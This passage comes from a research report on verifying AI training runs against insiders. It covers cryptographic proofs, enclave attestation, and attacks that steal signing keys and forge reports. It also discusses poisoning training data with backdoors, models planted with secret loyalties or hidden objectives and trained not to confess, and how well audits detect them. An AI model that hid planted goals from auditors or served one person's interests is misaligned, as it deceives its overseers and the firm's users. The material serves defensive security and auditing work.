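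### Folding many steps into one proof

Liao and colleagues prove all three parts of a training step: the forward pass that makes the predictions, the backward pass that computes the gradients, and the update. They do this for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computation than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The firm can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse the commitment at every step. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran the same software on a model with 7 billion weights. Work on the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds of each proof whether the input had 64 tokens (pieces of text) or 2,048, while the matching work on intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds.

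If each proof includes a hash of the weights before and after its step, the verifier can line the proofs up and see that none is missing. But then she has as many proofs to check as there were steps. Folding avoids this. Suppose the first step has to satisfy a₁·b₁ = c₁ and the second a₂·b₂ = c₂. The software draws a random number *r* and combines the values into a = a₁ + r·a₂ and b = b₁ + r·b₂. If both equations hold, then

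a·b = c₁ + r·(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) + r²·c₂

The prover must commit to the middle term before *r* is known. If either original equation is false, the combined one fails for all but at most two values of *r*, so the software only needs to keep the combined equation. It then folds the third step into that equation, then the fourth and so on, and proves a single equation at the end.

*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) tested a folding scheme called Nova on a small network that repeats the same calculation for each item in a sequence. The final proof was 1.4 kilobytes and took 7.9 milliseconds to check. Producing it took 59 seconds for 64 repetitions and about 210 seconds for 256. Folding keeps the verifier's work small, but the firm must still do the proving work for every step. The experiment covered running a network, not training one. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combined proofs over training steps without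 having to follow the order of training, but for networks with only millions of weights.

### Soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is sound if nobody with feasible computing power can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, calculate about 127 bits of security for their system, which puts forgery far beyond any existing computer. A proof system has zero knowledge if the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Neither property guarantees the other, so a system that resists forgery may still leak the weights.

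Soundness is the property of a proof that protects a firm against insiders. Zero knowledge is mostly unnecessary inside one firm, because the safety team verifying the run can usually see the weights and data. Even a leaky proof would reveal nothing to the team that it couldn't read in the files, and the firm can keep the proof in-house. A team with the files can also check the run without a proof by replaying the steps, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

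Dropping zero knowledge would not much reduce the computation needed for proofs, because most of it goes into the arithmetic and the commitments. A verifier who can read everything therefore has little reason to want a proof unless she distrusts every machine on which she could replay the training.

Zero knowledge is more useful in three situations:

- Directors without clearance. A non-executive director may sit on other boards and read papers on a device that the firm does not manage. She can check a proof without the firm giving one more person access to the weights.
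- Outside auditors. An audit firm may also work for rivals, and the developer may refuse to hand over its data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the training linked them. Auditors can later request further computations on the committed material, so they can ask a new question after a suspicion arises.
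- Teams that the firm keeps apart. A firm that hides its data filters from most staff, or trains on customers' confidential records, may not want the safety team to read everything. The data team could prove that the committed filter produced the training set without showing either.

In each case, whoever accepts the proof gives up the chance to check the data for poison, so someone else has to do it.

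### The secret left over from set-up

Some polynomial commitments depend on a secret number, usually written τ. Someone generates τ, publishes values derived from it, and is supposed to delete τ. An insider who keeps a copy of τ can forge proofs.

The widely used KZG scheme shows how. Its commitment to a polynomial *f* is C = f(τ)·G, where *G* is a public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying *G* by a number is easy, and working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible. To show that f(z) = y, the prover sends π = q(τ)·G, where q(X) = (f(X) − y)/(X − z). The verifier then checks, by a method that does not require knowing τ, that

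C − y·G = (τ − z)·π

If *y* is false, the division leaves a remainder, so no polynomial *q* exists and nobody can calculate a suitable π from the public list. But someone who knows τ can calculate π = (C − y·G)/(τ − z) directly, without *q*, so the check passes for any *y* they choose.

Inside one firm, the obvious person to run the set-up is an infrastructure engineer using a company machine, who is one of the people the proofs should constrain. Anyone who keeps a copy of the 32-byte secret can forge proofs that pass exactly as genuine ones do, until the firm replaces the list. Carelessness during set-up could therefore remove the main advantage of proofs over enclaves and signed logs.

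The simplest remedy is a proof system with no secret set-up. Liao and colleagues use commitments that need no such set-up, as do Liang and colleagues and systems that build their commitments from hashes and Merkle trees. Avoiding the secret need not make proving slower. When Xia and colleagues proved the same block of a language model with different commitments, the hash-based version took 9.3 seconds, compared with about 14 for the versions based on elliptic curves, one of which was KZG. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds instead of about 6. The proof was seven times as large, at 6.6 megabytes, but a few extra megabytes hardly matter inside a firm. The versions also used different number systems, so the commitments may not explain all of these differences.

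A firm should check every layer of its proof system, because anyone who can forge an inner proof can wrap it in a valid outer one. *ZK-HybridFL* uses an outer proof with no secret, but its inner circuit still relies on a KZG list. Akgül and colleagues offer KZG as an option for checking quotas on the training data.

The other remedy is a ceremony in which each participant in turn multiplies the secret by their own random number and then deletes that number, so that τ = τ₁·τ₂·…·τₙ. Nobody knows τ unless all *n* participants keep their numbers and pool them, so one honest outsider is enough to keep it secret. The audit firm, university or rival developer that witnesses the firm's transparency log could take part, each using its own hardware. Some lists work for any circuit up to a certain size, so a firm could also reuse one from a large public ceremony. The verifier would then check that the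 proof software uses that list.

### What a proof costs

The best-known measurement for a sizable network comes from Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At that rate, proving a million steps would take about 28 years. Liang and colleagues list another 218 seconds for commitments, which would bring the total to about 35 years if the firm had to repeat them at every step.

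Machines can prove different steps at once, so a thousand machines would cut 28 years to ten days. But frontier models are much larger than Kaizen's network. Even if proving time rose only in proportion to the number of weights, a single training step of a trillion-weight model would take 2.8 years to prove.

| System | What it trains | Proving one step | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, 2024 | Image network, 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 218 s |
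| ZkAudit, 2024 | Image network, 3.5 million weights | 328 s | Included |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | Small matrices added to language models with 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 s | 156–554 s |
| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | Small matrices added to an unnamed language model | 17–31 s (claimed) | Not listed separately |

Part of the overhead comes from the size of the numbers. Manufacturers design AI chips for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of a model with 7 billion weights, Liao and colleagues' software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fitted on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handled the layers one at a time.

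Xia and colleagues report that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. In their own tests, proving one step for a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has. They also found that checking a proof took 14–31% as long as producing it, or at least 46 seconds for that step. Liao and colleagues had reported checking times under 4 seconds for every model they tried. The two papers share an author, Taotao Wang, so bias against the system probably doesn't explain the slower figure. Each step has its own proof, so checking 3,000 steps at 46 seconds each would take a verifier about 38 hours.

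One of the newest systems with "proof of training" in its title, by Liang and colleagues, proves the loss of a finished checkpoint rather than the training steps. The developer commits to the checkpoint, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves the checkpoint's loss on them. The computation needed for the proof therefore does not depend on the length of the training run. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, by adding up the times from tests of the main operations on synthetic inputs.

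This is useful against a developer who tunes a model to a known test, but little help against a careful insider. Su and colleagues found that manipulated fine-tuning can change chosen answers while leaving benchmark results nearly unchanged. A tampered checkpoint could therefore also have nearly the same loss as an honest one. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

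### The claims of Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is "feasible today". They report proving a LoRA step in 16.8 seconds, or 31.2 seconds with larger added matrices, on sequences of 2,048 tokens. After folding, the final proof is 4.1 megabytes and takes 181 milliseconds to check. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reportedly rises by 2–3%. If these figures are right, a firm could prove a 3,000-step fine-tune overnight with little loss of model quality.

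These figures are hard to accept as they stand. Akgül and colleagues never name the base model, and Xia and colleagues list its size as not reported in their comparison of resource use. At the stated batch size of 64, 16.8 seconds per step is about a quarter of a second per example. Liao and colleagues needed 122 seconds to prove one example on their smallest model, with 3 billion weights. That is more than 400 times as long, and using two to four GPUs instead of one explains only a small part of the gap.

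The paper also contradicts itself. Its main dataset has 200,000 training pairs, or 3,125 steps per pass at 64 pairs per batch, but the paper reports folding times for passes of 10,000 steps. The text gives a saving of 10.8% for loosening one tolerance, while the results table shows about 20% for the same change. The bibliography misnames Kaizen's lead researchers, Kasra Abbaszadeh and Christodoulos Pappas, as Pegah Abbaszadeh and George J. Pappas. Akgül and colleagues say they publish the materials needed to rebuild their software, but give no address for them.

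The results may be correct, but nobody else can check them, so a firm should treat the paper as a design and not as evidence about cost.

The design has its own weakness against insiders. To allow for rounding and approximated functions, the circuit accepts any new weight within a small interval around the calculated value. Akgül and colleagues argue that an attacker can't exploit this because the proof enforces the limit at every step and chains the steps together by hash. The chain fixes which values the firm used, but an insider could still push every step towards the same edge of the interval. Over 3,000 steps, those small pushes could add up to a deliberate change.

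### Stages short enough to prove today

Proofs that cost a thousand times as much as the original computation are too expensive for most of a frontier run. Proving a $100 million training run would cost about $100 billion. Proving the 20 post-training segments of the running example, which account for $2 million of that run, would cost about $2 billion.

A developer could afford to prove a small fine-tune. Suppose it adds a LoRA adjustment to a model with 13 billion weights, using 1,000 examples, one per step. At the highest proving times that Liao and colleagues report, including commitments, each example takes about 800 GPU-seconds. The whole proof would take roughly 220 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on eight GPUs, and cost about $450 at $2 per GPU-hour. With 100,000 examples it would cost around $45,000, which is still affordable for an important model. The estimate assumes that proving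 time per example stays the same in larger batches, and it applies only to the kind of fine-tuning tested, which added matrices in one place per layer.

Fine-tuning to correct a model's refusals late in training could be a job of this size, and like any late stage of training, it is an attractive target for an insider. The firm would have to do the fine-tuning in the same arithmetic the proof uses, commit to the result, and check separately that merging the added matrices into the main weights gave the released checkpoint. The proof would start from the committed base model, so it could not reveal tampering in any earlier stage.

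Reinforcement learning is harder to prove because the model writes much of the text it learns from, and a full proof would also have to cover the generation of that text. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, a recent system proved 86 tokens a minute for a model with only 270 million weights. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token answer would take nearly 12 minutes, and proving a million such answers would take 22 years on one machine.

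That obstacle may shrink quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a claim by a company called Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100 GPU. At that speed, proving a million answers would take about 220 GPU-days and cost around $10,000. The claim comes from a company blog post that no reviewer has checked, and it covers only generating the answers, not the weight updates that follow.

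## Physical access to the machines

Proofs are too expensive for most of a frontier run, and a verifier who replays segments will usually replay only a sample. Signed reports from enclaves could cover every segment at a price a large developer might accept, provided the firm's own staff can't forge them. A verifier trusts a report because only the chip should hold the key that signed it. In the autumn of 2025, academic teams stole such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. Defenders of enclaves had often said this would take a specialist laboratory, and earlier research had put the cost of equipment for spying on a server's memory traffic at about $170,000.

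### Three attacks on server memory

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all rely on a small device attached to the server's memory. The newest servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

| Attack | What it defeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Researchers extracted a signing key and forged reports that passed Intel's verification software |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on DDR4 servers | Researchers could read and change protected memory |
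| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 servers | Researchers extracted an Intel signing key from a fully updated machine and forged reports at the highest trust level |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues say in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two DDR4 attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. Those times presumably exclude the months of preparation, but an insider could reuse much of the published work.

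According to the survey, the forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements, yet Intel's check still rated the machine "UpToDate", its best status. An insider with such a key could train segment 990 on poisoned batches on an ordinary server and then sign a report that listed the declared batches and the approved code. The report would pass every check that a verifier runs on a genuine one.

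On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a different kind of key, which belonged to software running inside the protected virtual machine. Such an attack would still matter for training, because an insider who copied the key of the enclave that coordinates a cluster could admit any machine to the run.

Nvidia's GPU protection also failed, although nobody extracted a key from a GPU. It relies on the protected virtual machine on the main processor. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own and run GPU work without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation.

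### The chip makers' replies

*TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's announcement on the day the research came out, repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of the company's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies expect whoever runs the data centre to keep attackers away from the servers. That is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about other customers, but it leaves a gap for an AI developer whose suspects include the people who run the data centre.

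Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors through a software update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the version of SGX for personal computers resisted attacks that use a device on the memory itself, because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. That version also protected only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. In September 2026, Sakurai still thought it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. AMD recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the software that manages virtual machines, but it does not stop these attacks.

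Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft. The TEE.fail team set up a bot that issued fake reports signed with a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists so that those reports would fail verification. The company warned that a verifier using an old saved copy of the list would still accept them. An insider is unlikely to reveal a theft, so revocation mostly helps after someone has discovered the tampering by other means.

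### A key taken from someone else's server

The stolen key can come from a machine outside the firm, where the data centre's guards, cameras and locked cabinets offer no protection. Once Chuang and colleagues had a key, they could sign forged reports on any computer. An infrastructure administrator could therefore buy a used server, extract its key at home and use it at work to falsely attest that training ran in an enclave.

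The verifier can defend against this by checking which chip signed the report. Every processor has a unique identifier, and the chip maker's certificate ties the signing key to it. If the verifier keeps a list of the firm's own chips and rejects reports from all others, a key from a chip the administrator keeps at home is useless. The list of chips needs the same protection as the list of approved code.

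With the list in place, the insider has to attack a server that the firm uses. Attacking one may be enough, because the stolen key would let an unprotected server pass as a protected one, and a single unprotected server can poison a run.

### Who can reach both the server and its software

The usual reply is that a real data centre makes this kind of access difficult. The survey describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites, and calls an attack like TEE.fail "loud" because several people would have to know about it. But it concedes that brief access through an insider would make the attack cheap and fast.

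TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, so a visitor with no account could not carry out the attack on a running machine. The roles below are typical, though firms divide them differently.

| Role | Can open the server | Controls its operating system | If the firm rents from a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Yes, as part of the job | On machines in for repair | Works for the provider |
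| Infrastructure administrator | Sometimes, on request | Yes | Loses physical access; keeps the operating system only if the firm rents whole machines |
| Engineer who tests new hardware | Yes | Yes, on test machines | Works for the provider |
| Training engineer | Rarely | Sometimes | No physical access |
| Guard or cleaner | Can enter the room, but not the cabinets | No | Works for the provider |

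Engineers who test hardware are the most obvious concern, followed by administrators at firms small enough that the same people install and run the servers. Repair technicians are a less obvious concern. A server under repair is off the production network, and the technician has a good reason to open it and can start it with different software without anyone objecting. The attestation report may not reveal that someone has replaced the host's operating system, because enclaves are designed not to trust it. If 1% of a cluster of 1,250 servers is under repair at any time, about a dozen listed machines are exposed in this way. A key extracted during repair remains useful after the server returns to service.

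An insider can attack one generation of processors without visiting the machines. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first to support SEV-SNP, using only control of the host and its firmware, which an administrator can have remotely. They extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, which let them forge valid reports for any firmware version, including ones newer than the chip was running. The attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. Responding to the second half of the attack, AMD said its expert did not believe "any action is necessary", because it depends on that earlier flaw.

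A developer should refuse reports from Milan chips in any declared run. AMD has released updates for other software attacks that researchers published in 2026, such as FABRICKED and StackWarp, so a verifier who requires current firmware is better protected against them.

### Renting the machines

Renting machines from a cloud provider separates administrative access from physical access better than most firms could on their own. The developer's administrators cannot enter the provider's buildings, and the provider's technicians have no reason to favour one version of a customer's model over another. An insider at either company would need an accomplice at the other to gain both kinds of access.

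The provider's staff could then tamper with the machines too. The survey suggests that a software attack on the provider's side would be harder to notice than a physical one. It could come through start-up settings that the attestation report doesn't measure or through the team that builds the firmware, and one privileged employee might manage it alone. A government could also compel the provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. These are serious problems for a developer that fears a state, but one that fears a disgruntled engineer is probably safer with a large provider than with its own server room.

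Developers that own a cloud business get less from this arrangement, because the same chief executive oversees both the training team and the data-centre staff. They would have to rent a competitor's machines to get an independent host, and few would want to put their weights on them.

### Locks, seals and second people

A developer that owns its buildings can create some of the same separation. The most useful rule is that nobody opens a server in the training cluster alone. The second person should come from a different department and know what a normal repair looks like, so that they can recognize when someone attaches an extra part. Covering a site round the clock takes about five people, which costs $750,000 a year at $150,000 each. Running 10,000 chips at $2 an hour costs roughly $175 million a year.

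Numbered seals on each chassis show whether someone has opened it between inspections. They work only if the person who checks the numbers doesn't also hold the spare seals. Camera recordings are similarly unreliable if the people being recorded control them, so they should go to a department that the infrastructure chief does not run. A camera can catch someone spending fifteen minutes at an open server, but only if somebody has a reason to check the recording.

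The firm can compare records to decide which camera footage to review. Fitting a device to a server's memory normally means shutting the server down, and the job scheduler logs the outage. The firm should review the footage when an outage has no repair ticket or when a door entry has no outage to explain it. The comparison is easy to automate, and an insider would have to falsify the scheduler, ticket and door records to evade it.

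After a technician has repaired an Intel server and the seals are back on, a second person should perform a factory reset of SGX, which gives the machine a new instance identity. A verifier who checks that identity will then reject reports made with a key taken during the repair. The same step suits newly delivered servers, since someone could have had access to them in the warehouse or on the lorry.

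### Operator endorsements

An operator endorsement is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a particular organisation. It lets an outside auditor check the firm's private list of chips. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). A July draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines the format. The owner, or someone acting for the owner, signs a file that ties the machine's instance identity to the owner's name. The verifier then checks that the identity in the file exactly matches the one in the attestation report.

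Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it. Intel does not sign, and the signer need not be the owner. At an AI developer, the infrastructure chief would naturally sign, but also has the most to gain from endorsing a server in the wrong building. An auditor or the company secretary could hold the signing key instead, and sign after walking through the data centre and matching chips to cabinets.

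The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default. A developer could instead set the lifetime to the length of a training run plus a margin and issue new endorsements for each run. Checking them takes very little time. Sakurai's similar system, TEE Anchor, added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel hardware, or around 7 seconds for 1,250 servers.

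According to Sakurai, Intel was shipping POE with its standard attestation software by September 2026. POE covers only Intel processors. AMD provides an equivalent key to cloud providers registered with it, but an AI developer running its own servers probably couldn't get one. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs, but it is a prototype, and its Arm tests ran on emulated hardware. It also relies on a permanent chip identifier, so a reset does not invalidate a stolen key and the organisation has to revoke the machine's certificate.

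When the Ritual employee's survey appeared, attestation reports from Amazon's and Microsoft's enclaves already carried the operator's signature. Google's reports for Intel and AMD virtual machines did not, though work on a link was reportedly under way.

Endorsements solve the problem of the server in the garage, but they protect much less against a technician inside the right building. Sakurai expressly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. A registry called Proof of Cloud comes closer to protecting against insiders. Several independent organisations run it jointly, inspecting machines in person and adding each one by majority vote. At the time of the survey, only the human inspections were in operation. A developer could do something similar by asking its log witnesses to send someone to the data centre once per training run.

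### Signing modules, log servers and replay machines

Besides enclaves, an insider can reach the hardware security modules where a careful firm stores the keys that sign its records. These devices are built to erase their keys if someone opens them, but an insider standing beside one with an operator's card can have it sign a false statement without opening it. The firm can guard against this by setting the module to require cards from two departments and housing it in a different building from the training servers.

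Someone who can reach the log server can remove or destroy its disks. Witnesses who hold the last root hash will notice if an altered log replaces the original, but they cannot restore the missing entries. A complete copy at another site makes it possible to restore them and needs a few gigabytes of storage.

Replay doesn't depend on a chip's signing key, but the firm has to guard the machines it runs on. Replaying the 20 post-training segments on a tenth of the cluster occupies 125 servers for about 20 days. The safety team's office can't hold that many servers, but a locked cage can, with its own administrators and list of people allowed in.

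AFTUNE's checks are small enough to fit on one server, which the verifier can choose at random once the segment's hashes are in the log. If an insider has physically tampered with five of 1,250 servers, the chance that the check runs on one of them is 0.4%. The enclave on the chosen server still keeps out remote administrators. Random selection is far more effective against physical attacks, which take time on every machine, than against an attack on software that every server shares.

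Cryptographic proofs are the least exposed to physical tampering, since taking apart the computer that produces them would not help an insider forge one. The machines that need guarding are the verifier's and, if the proof system has a secret set-up, the ones that generated the secret. A developer that has the resources to prove a small late-stage fine-tune could do so on rented servers with no special guarding, if it is willing to put the weights there.

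## When the declared run was itself poisoned

Locked cages, enclaves and exact replays can show at most that the declared run happened as declared. An insider who helped choose what went into that run can pass all of those checks without forging anything.

A true claim about a model's training history shows only that the checkpoint came from its declared inputs, and some insiders choose those inputs. Better chips and more efficient proofs don't solve this, because they affect only what happens after the firm commits to the inputs.

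### The case for examining the model instead

On one view, the possibility of a poisoned declared run means that history is the wrong thing to check. A board wants to know whether the model will act against the firm or its users, and a training record is only indirect evidence of that. Questioning the model or analysing its weights is more direct, and could reveal hidden behaviour from any source, whether a data engineer's planted examples, a stranger's poisoned web page, an altered training segment or an accident. Of these, even a perfect system for tracing the model's history would reveal only the altered segment.

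Examining the model is also easier to organise than tracing its history. The examiner needs a copy of the file and some computing time, and can repeat the work whenever the tools improve. Tracing requires the cooperation of everyone who handled the run. On this view, a firm that can afford only one should examine the model.

How convincing this is depends on how easily an insider can poison a declared run and how reliably anyone can find the effects of the poisoning by examining the model.

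### A poisoned document and a loyal model

The AI developer Anthropic has published an example of a poisoned document. It begins with an ordinary sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random words and symbols. A model that trains on enough documents like this learns to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appears, and otherwise behaves normally.

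Suppose someone has given a model a secret loyalty by training it to protect the chief executive, and the firm uses it to summarise internal reports. When asked about an audit, the model writes an accurate summary but leaves out the one finding that would embarrass him. It does this without a trigger phrase and without having been told about this audit beforehand.

Banerjee and Aarne think that the same kind of poisoning could produce a simple backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. A loyal model has to work out what would serve its master in situations the attacker didn't foresee. They judged that models in early 2026 lacked the awareness and independence to do this, but might soon acquire them. Behavior that looks like a loyalty has already appeared in a deployed model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper,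 mentions a frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. Half of them ranged from 600 million to 13 billion weights and trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents of the gibberish kind at random through the data, and trained each combination three times.

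They then measured how much the trigger phrase raised the perplexity of the text a model wrote after it, meaning how much less predictable the text became. A rise of 50 made the text noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage.

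Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues come closer to what an insider would do. The researchers trained Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. A firm therefore can't count on clean data to dilute the effect of examples that an insider adds to its post-training data.

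One of their smaller experiments is more encouraging for a verifier who replays segments. Poisoned examples made up between a tenth and a half of each affected batch, and the attack needed more of them in total when the batches were denser. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack works only after a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If they are right, an insider who adds undeclared examples to a run will struggle to fit them all into one training step, and spreading them over more steps gives a random replay a better chance of catching one.

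The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the study may not be enough to plant a secret loyalty. Switching to gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant vulnerable code or a way past safety rules. The largest model in the study was tiny by frontier standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

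### What a filter would have to catch

Developers filter their training data, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could still plant a backdoor through a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text by supplying poisoned text equal to about 0.00029% of the training data. They assume a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight, and take 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens, as enough to plant a backdoor. Because the filter lets through one part in a thousand, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens.

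Souly and colleagues give the average length of their poisoned documents as 1,680 tokens, which raises the totals by almost half:

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must supply | Tokens at 1,150 each | Tokens at 1,680 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 420,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 420 million |

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times as large as the biggest one Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes, as Banerjee and Aarne say, that the filter never discards good text. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean text, the firm would lose a trillion tokens of useful data. Poison would then make up only about one token in 3,500 of the flagged material, so staff who sampled it to check for an attack would mostly read clean pages.

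A less obvious assumption is that every poisoned document has the same chance of being caught. This probably makes an outsider's attack look too easy, because a quarter of a million similar documents would be a large campaign, and once the filter had caught some, engineers could look for the rest. It also makes an insider's attack look far too hard. Someone who can read the filter's code can keep rewriting a document until it passes, and someone who can write to the dataset after filtering needs only the original 250.

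An insider could also weaken the filters or tamper with the data that trained them, so the declared run should include the filters. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the firm test them by planting samples it knows to be malicious. If the filters let these through, something is wrong with them.

### How much an auditor can find in the weights

If examining the finished model worked reliably, poison in the declared data would matter less. The best recent measurement of how well this works is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted an investigation as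 a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools for reading the model's internal activity did less well overall but helped with some models.

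Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. If a model had learned it from documents describing it, the agent found the answer more than 80% of the time using the best tool. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if the researchers had used their stronger method of training it not to confess. A real insider would choose the training method with the auditors in mind.

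Sheshadri and colleagues used a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their investigator. A stronger one would probably do better, though the investigator was also allowed a generous ten guesses per investigation. A board still could not treat a clean result from this kind of test as strong evidence that a model is honest. Audits limited to querying a model have already missed planted loyalties, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

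None of the 13 sets of tools that Sheshadri and colleagues compared included the model's training data.

### What complete records add

A true training history does not prove that a model is clean, because the declared inputs may themselves be poisoned. Complete records still take away the insider's easiest option, which is to train on harmful data privately and then delete it, leaving auditors with only the weights. If the firm can show that the model came from the declared run, any poison must be in the declared inputs, and the firm has a copy of those.

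An exercise from 2025 suggests how much an auditor's access matters. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the scoring software used in its training would rate highly. The model had learned about that software's supposed errors from invented documents in its training data. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three that could inspect the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Searching the training data was one of the techniques that worked, but the exercise can't show how far the successful teams would have got with the data alone, because they also had the weights. It also didn't test whether auditors could find a hidden loyalty to someone.

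Storing the data is cheap compared with storing checkpoints. At about four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens take up 400 terabytes, as much as 33 snapshots of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Searching the data costs more than storing it. If a small AI model can read a million tokens for five cents, one pass over the whole collection costs $5 million. Post-training data is far smaller. Searching a million examples of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100, so the firm could repeat the search whenever anyone raises a suspicion. Ten people could also read 100,000 of the examples in about a month, spending a minute on each.

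Auditors can also use the data to decide what to ask the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that inspects a fine-tuning dataset and the model before and after training, then tests the model for problems it suspects from the data. It was built to protect services that let customers fine-tune a developer's model. The agent caught about half of the harmful jobs, including some that hid their content in a cipher, and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. A firm that ran it on 100 internal fine-tunes a month would wrongly investigate about one colleague a month, which is tolerable, but an insider would still have an even chance of escaping detection.

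### Searching after something goes wrong

The search becomes easier once someone has seen the model misbehave, because investigators then know what they are looking for. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, trace a malicious suggestion from a code-writing model back to the examples that taught it. They fine-tuned models on 80,000 clean Python files plus, in most of their tests, 20 poisoned ones. Their method has three steps:

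1. A separate language model reads the malicious suggestion and describes what makes the code unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names.
2. Search software compares the unsafe fragment with every function in the training files and keeps the closest matches.
3. The language model reads each match and decides whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

Gao and colleagues report high accuracy against ten kinds of attack, including two designed to evade their method. The method needs the full fine-tuning data but not a record of how each example changed the weights, which developers seldom keep. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) gets a similar result by analysing the model's internal representations. Given a prompt that triggered a backdoor, its method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while older methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so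 alike.

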